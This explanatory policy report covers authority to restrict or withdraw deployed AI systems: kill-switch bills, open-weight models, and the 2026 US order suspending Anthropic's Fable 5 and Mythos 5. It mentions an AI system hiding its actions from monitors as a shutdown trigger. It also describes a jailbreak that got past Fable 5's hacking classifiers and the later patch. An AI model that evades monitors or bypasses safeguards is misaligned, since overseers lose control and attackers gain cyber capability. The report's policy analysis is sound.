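# Who holds the authority to reverse AI deployment, and when it should be triggered

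## What reversing an AI deployment means and who can order it

Companies release AI systems before anyone knows everything those systems can do, and some faults are discovered only after millions of people have started using a system. Somebody then has to decide whether to stop it, often on thin evidence, and it is often unclear who has the right to do so. The company that built the system can usually switch it off, but loses business if it does. A government may have no law that covers the case. For some systems, nobody can reach every copy to switch it off. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* in September 2026 that a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic had just suggested mandatory kill switches, and that a bill to require them was already before the US Congress.

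Reversing an AI deployment means restricting, suspending, rolling back or withdrawing a system that is already in use. People may have come to rely on the system, which makes a reversal harder to order and harder to get right than cancelling a release. Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped a planned model called Astra 6.1 because internal tests had shown that it did not meet safety standards. The public had never had the model, so cancelling it interrupted no customer's work.

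Reversal authority is the recognised power to order a reversal, whether it comes from law, contract, ownership or a vote. The holder is the person or body that has this power. An engineer who is able to stop a model does not necessarily have the authority to do so.

### From a patch to permanent withdrawal

Whoever holds the authority to reverse a deployment usually has options between leaving the system alone and shutting it down for good. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on incident response in cybersecurity to sort a developer's options into five groups: restricting particular users, capping how often people use the model, limiting its features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. A set of responses that runs from mild to severe like this is called graduated measures.

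The mildest option is a patch, which keeps the system running but changes what it will do. A developer might add a filter that catches outputs resembling malware or the genome of a virus. Restricting access goes a little further. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its customers' hourly prompt limit, then learns that a political group has used the higher limit to run a destabilisation campaign with AI agents. The company restores a cap for everyone except a pre-approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

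A company can also remove one feature and keep the rest of the product. According to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026), several large technology firms did this in the summer of 2026, within days of launching the features. In a rollback, the company replaces the current version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside evaluation found that an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A suspension takes the whole system offline but allows it to return later. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 on a US government order, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026).

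Permanent withdrawal is the most extreme form of reversal. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that companies do shut models down, but note that neither model had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model once many other products run on it. That seems right, so these early withdrawals are weak evidence of what a company would do with a product that hospitals or banks use every day.

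Legal texts sometimes give these words narrower meanings. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to a system that organisations already have, and means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal in this sense could therefore leave existing customers with a working system, whereas in ordinary speech "withdrawal" usually covers both actions.

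### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All of these measures assume that someone still controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. Makers of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, often keep the weights on computers they own or rent. Users send requests over the internet and get answers, but never possess the model. If the company stops responding to requests, everyone loses access at once. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that at a local level a cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since it can amount to unplugging a cable.

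An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so its maker cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version because it ran the model itself. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

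Developers also lose control over the milder measures. A developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for all users at once, but cannot make people who have downloaded a model install an update. Those people can also switch off any filter that came with the model, or retrain it to remove its built-in refusals. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their scheme for this reason, calling their proposed restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

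Short of a recall, hosting sites can still delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Delisting does much less to stop a determined person who already has a copy or knows where someone has reposted one. Its effect also depends on how thoroughly a site removes models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. In July 2026 the site was hosting more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised that their safeguards had been removed.

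A government could target the same intermediaries. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban would reach both the hosting sites and the cloud companies whose servers run these models, and would make a banned model about as unattractive to ordinary businesses as anything else on the dark web. The essay concedes that offshore facilities and foreign users would mostly escape. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) takes a similar view of export controls, arguing that they can work only at the right chokepoints. These measures can reduce the number of people using a model, perhaps by a lot, but they do not recall copies already distributed.

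Open weights also limit what a reversal of a hosted model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. If that gap holds, withdrawing a hosted frontier model keeps its abilities from the public only for some months, until people can download a comparable model. A hosted model can be recalled only while its weights remain secret. The same report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but judged that security at AI companies might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

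### Four kinds of holder

The company that runs a hosted model has the broadest power to reverse its deployment. It can cut off some or all users worldwide within hours, but it cannot recall any weights it has published. Other firms in the supply chain have narrower powers over the same product. In November 2026, Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie AI, which had 11 million monthly users, from its App Store worldwide after reports that the app's characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). Apple had not made the chatbot and could stop only its distribution through the App Store.

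A national government or regulator can give orders to the developers, hosting sites and cloud companies within its jurisdiction, but has little power over anyone outside it. The European Commission has comparable power across the EU. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission edition), it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that it could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

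An international body could in principle stop a system in many countries at once, though it would normally have to work through its members' governments. In July 2025, countries were still some way from giving any body that power. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) surveyed the field that month and found no established common standards for the safety of advanced AI. The United States and Britain had also declined to sign the declaration from that year's AI summit in Paris.

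Voters can hold the authority to reverse a deployment where the law provides for a referendum or ballot measure. The result is binding only in the territory that votes. Such a vote is also more likely to concern a law or a physical project, such as a data centre that needs a permit, than a particular model.

### Four questions about any order to stop

The same four questions help compare holders as different as these: who decides, what triggers the decision, who carries it out, and how the order ends or comes up for review. The bill that Hall mentioned, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a useful example because its text covers all four. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

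A trigger is the event or finding that permits or requires a reversal. The bill's trigger is a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds, such as a system hiding its actions from the people monitoring it, require no victims. Thresholds vary considerably. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, although meeting that definition does not by itself stop a deployment.

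Once the Secretary had made the finding, the bill would allow an order but not require one. This leaves the Secretary with discretion, the freedom to decide at the time whether the evidence justifies a reversal. A pre-committed trigger is stricter because it specifies in advance both the condition for acting and the response that must follow. For example, a company might commit to suspending a model whenever a test shows that the model has a specified dangerous capability.

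O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic restrictions where a failure would spread too fast for people to react, or where a company needs to be held to its own thresholds. They want people to decide where the thresholds have missed a problem or the case needs careful thought. But Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that the people in charge of a switch might have to use it before they had all the information.

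The third question, who carries out the order, can have a different answer from the first. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls whoever has technical control of a given switch the "intervention owner", who may not be the developer. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Whoever issues an order therefore has to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it has worked. Under the House bill, the AI company would carry out the order and confirm that it had done so, and the Secretary would have to verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

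The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer. Under a default rule, which settles what happens if nobody decides, silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill has no sunset clause, a rule that ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it, so an order would presumably stand until the Secretary or a court lifted it.

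Default rules matter even more for the AI system itself. In most arrangements, it keeps running until somebody acts to stop it. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that engineers could build the opposite rule into the chips in data centres. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, so the system would shut down if they stopped sending messages, even if nothing was wrong.

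### False stops and missed stops

A holder can order a reversal when the system was not dangerous enough to justify it (a false stop), or fail to order one that was justified (a missed stop). False stops can do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting a model down may break the applications of businesses that use it, which in some industries could lead to loss of life. Missed stops are probably easier to recognise afterwards, because the harm happens and people can trace it. After a false stop, the holder can always claim that the danger was real and that the order prevented the harm.

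Besides honest error, arrangements for reversal also face the dangers of disuse and abuse. Disuse occurs when nobody exercises the authority, perhaps because many people share it and each waits for the others, or because stopping is expensive. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even when one is trivial to build. Abuse occurs when a holder uses an emergency power against a target that poses no emergency, or keeps an order in force after the emergency has passed.

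## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers were already using. Officials said there was an emergency, while critics suspected them of punishing a company they disliked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) called the order the first time the government had stepped in explicitly to limit the release of a frontier model.

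### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and patch flaws in important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on those safeguards.

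Some officials were already uneasy. Weeks earlier, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Yet nobody seems to have tried to stop the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

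The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. It is unclear whether they had begun the tests on their own initiative. Fortune (2026) noted a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. Then on Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks endanger banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. At least five other firms called senior officials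 that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at the company said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic did not comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, then told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to expect a letter imposing export controls, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back when he realised the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

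### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law because no US statute gave him a general power to withdraw an AI model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

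Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters are attractive because the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general rule would need. Commerce does not publish them. It had sent them fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China but had never written one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

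The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick, however, applied the licence requirement to every destination in the world and to every "foreign person", wherever that person was.

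The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. The rule applies to people working on temporary visas, but not to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence before some of its own engineers could use its model.

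The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic cut off everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the order took effect at once, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that the administration wanted a worldwide suspension and used a licence requirement for foreigners because that was the legal form available. The order also had no sunset clause, and the licence requirement would last "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

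### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The main legal question about the order is whether Anthropic exports anything to Canada when someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, since the user receives text from Anthropic's servers but the model's weights stay where they are. If this is not an export, the Commerce Department had no authority over most of the use it stopped.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS took the view that giving someone remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the software itself does not change hands. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives had passed it in January, which suggests that its members did not think the department already had that power.

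For foreigners inside the United States, the dispute depends on what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and that a 2016 BIS rule did not treat merely potential access as a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The essay also considers the objection that access might amount to handing over the technology, because foreigners could copy much of the model's ability through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training a second model on the answers. Under the existing regulations, however, giving a foreigner a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though people can laboriously work out the source code from it.

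Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool, that answer might be an export even though the model never moved. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter was about the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

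The objections to the order seem stronger than the case for it. The department's claim is most convincing for the weights, but controlling the weights would have affected only the Anthropic staff who handle them, not the public using Fable 5. To stop public use, the department had to treat access as an export, which contradicted its own published opinions.

No court appears to have decided whether the department had the power under the 2018 act to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23 to have the order struck down, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded that power. The suit was still pending a week later when the department withdrew the controls, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for. A judge could still have found a live dispute, because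 Lutnick said the restrictions might return. Without a ruling, the next company to receive such a letter will probably have to argue the question from the beginning.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. He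 argued that anything that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and denied that the action was linked to the company's earlier quarrels with the government.

Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so the account is second-hand, though probably well informed. The administration gave no official explanation in the days after the order.

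Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

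Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of June 30. It had run the same tasks on weaker models, and three that it named, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one case in which Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The statement of June 12 had not mentioned any exploit code, a significant omission because writing an exploit is closer to an attack than finding a bug is. But if Haiku could write the same code, the jailbreak had not unlocked a capability specific to Mythos.

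Some outside experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only the sort of questions defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. This support is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, but Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and most of the signers had probably not read it.

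Nobody outside the dispute could check the most important facts. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the results are not public. Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The order would look much more reasonable if the suspicion was correct, but the evidence for it is not public either.

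Outsiders also cannot know exactly what Anthropic refused. Both sides' accounts imply that it kept Fable 5 online when officials wanted it down, but it is unclear whether it also refused a feasible repair. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say that no one knows how to build those. If that was the demand on June 12, Anthropic could have met it only by withdrawing the model. A narrower repair was possible, because the company made one before the end of the month.

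### The terms of the return

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks went slowly. According to the US official, the company first tried to show that it had already resolved everything. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, told it that its changes were not good enough. The models were still offline on June 18, when an Anthropic executive in Seoul predicted that they would be back within days. Some accounts incorrectly give June 18 as the date they returned.

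Mythos 5 came back first, and only in part. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5 and those safeguards had caused the alarm. This order makes sense only because the government could choose who used Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to a copy of the letter reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

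On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, about 19 days after it went offline. Under Lutnick's conditions, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He also said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if the company broke its promises.

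Anthropic gave more detail about its own commitments, which were to give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first of these. Governments could use such a scale to set a trigger in advance, although a scale that the industry writes for itself may well make that trigger hard to reach.

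The repair was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with keeping the model offline for almost three weeks, unless CAISI thought the old safeguards were good in general and objected only to this gap. The public has only Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's view of the old safeguards.

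### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic complained that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That was the size of the potential audience, and the harm to most of them was probably modest. Fable 5 had been out for less than four days, so few businesses can have depended on it yet, and the company's other models kept working. If the order had come a year after the launch, the same 19-day outage could have done far more damage.

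Some customers did report serious harm. Legion told the court that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" damage to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion was seeking an urgent injunction, so it had a strong incentive to describe its losses in strong terms. Companies with foreign staff also had to deal with other software that might call the models in the background. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to be ready to block or reroute such connections and to record when access stopped.

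The order also deprived allied countries of a security tool. Many of the organisations on Anthropic's earlier list were overseas, and they had wanted Mythos to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. They lost access along with everyone else and had no part in the decision. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners, after more than 100 American organisations had regained theirs. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to build AI that it controls.

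The order may also have made American AI companies look like riskier investments. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $965 billion. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would frighten investors and that Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He was guessing on the night of the shutdown, and the quick settlement presumably reduced both risks.

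### Whether the order was justified

The order's defenders can point first to its speed. A procedure that took a month would have been useless if attackers had been about to use Fable 5 against banks or power grids. Amazon's warning was also unusually credible, because the company had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success and no obvious reason to invent a problem. And Anthropic itself had publicly said how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote in a post quoted by Kahn that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that "takes you at your word". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had moved to fix it or pause access.

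These points make a good case for a short suspension. On the afternoon of June 12, officials had a serious report from a competent source and could not yet know how much the jailbreak unlocked. An unnecessary pause would have deprived users of a new product for a few days, a much smaller harm than the major attack that waiting might have allowed.

They do much less to justify how the government went about it. There was no published standard, so no company could have known in advance what kind of jailbreak would lead to a shutdown. Anthropic believes that every model on the market is vulnerable to some jailbreak, and argued that applying the same rule to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. The company also had no written evidence to work from, so it had to guess what it was supposed to fix. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions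 about what was missing. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what the technical findings were, whether other models had the same ability, what would get the order lifted and who would decide.

The treatment of other companies is harder still to defend. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That would be a fair answer if the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos could do, but on Anthropic's evidence it unlocked only what weaker models already offered, and those stayed on sale. According to The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, another official said the directive was specific to how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns. A company's refusal to cooperate can be a good reason to compel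 it, but it does not make the model more dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order, which weakened the claim that it had nothing to do with old disputes.

On the public evidence, this was probably a false stop, at least after the first few days. Evidence that a hostile group really had access to Mythos could change that judgment. The government's gains included a tighter classifier and earlier access to future models, but it might have obtained both without an 18-day ban.

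### The voluntary framework of June 2

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models had advanced enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14.

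The executive order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing for the release of new models. Lutnick's letter then required licences for two of them. The two documents do not formally contradict each other, because the order also preserves any authority that departments already have by law. But a company reading the order on June 2 would not have expected what happened on June 12. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. However, the order placed no duty on Anthropic, and the 60-day period still had seven weeks to run.

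The framework also had no procedure for withdrawing a model after release, although it provided for testing beforehand. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a gap afterwards. Some faults will always be discovered only after release, so even a thorough system of advance testing needs a rule for responding to them.

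After the shutdown, taking part looked less voluntary. One person told Axios that the letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to defy the White House. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company thought best.

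On June 10, two days before an improvised order took his company's models offline, Amodei called for a compulsory system for checking advanced models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified third parties test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials would be able to block or discourage the deployment of any model the testers judged too dangerous. The Decoder reports that this would include withdrawing models already in use, and that Amodei based the proposal on the US aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they fly. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

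Anthropic repeated the position on the night of the shutdown, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Amodei had published the essay setting out this position before Jassy spoke to Bessent, though it also suited a company under an order it disliked. Under his proposal, an independent assessment would have come before any order, but Lutnick's letter arrived before Anthropic had seen any of the government's evidence in writing.

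## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the misuse of emergency powers

Less than four months before the export-control order of June 2026, the same administration had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In that earlier case, the officials were also Anthropic's customers, and a customer can normally stop buying a product for any reason. The dispute is over whether they went further and used a law written against saboteurs to punish a supplier for publicly disagreeing with them. One federal court found that they had, while another upheld part of what they did.

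### The dispute over two uses of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), nobody at the Pentagon treated these limits as a security risk at the time. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

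That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and let the Pentagon use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected mainly to a supplier having any say over his department. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power". He gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead force it to supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the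 government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The Pentagon had good reason not to depend on a company that might object to a lawful operation, and Anthropic could reasonably decline to sell its product for a use it thought unsafe. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so the two sides could have parted without any finding about national security.

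### What agencies and contractors had to remove

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

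Civilian agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, took Anthropic's models off a shared AI platform, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury followed on Monday, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks.

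The formal designation, dated March 3, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence work or to command forces. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even to write software for a Pentagon national security system. Many companies had already reacted to the broader version. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

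The Pentagon justified the exclusion with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Part of the reason was Michael's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits.

Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems, and could not see users' prompts. A new version had to pass the Pentagon's own tests before anyone installed it. Only the government and its contractors could cut off users.

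### The California ruling

Hegseth made two designations on March 3 under different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the first designation, the president's order and Hegseth's post. She blocked all three measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27.

The statute before Lin, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks through the global supply of computer equipment. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Nobody had ever applied the label to an American company, according to the March decision quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Lin held that the statute concerns covert acts, and that a supplier does not become a potential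 saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term.

Lin also found that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, but the officials could still win by proving that they would have taken them anyway. Hegseth had accused the company in a post of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk. The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the limits had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.

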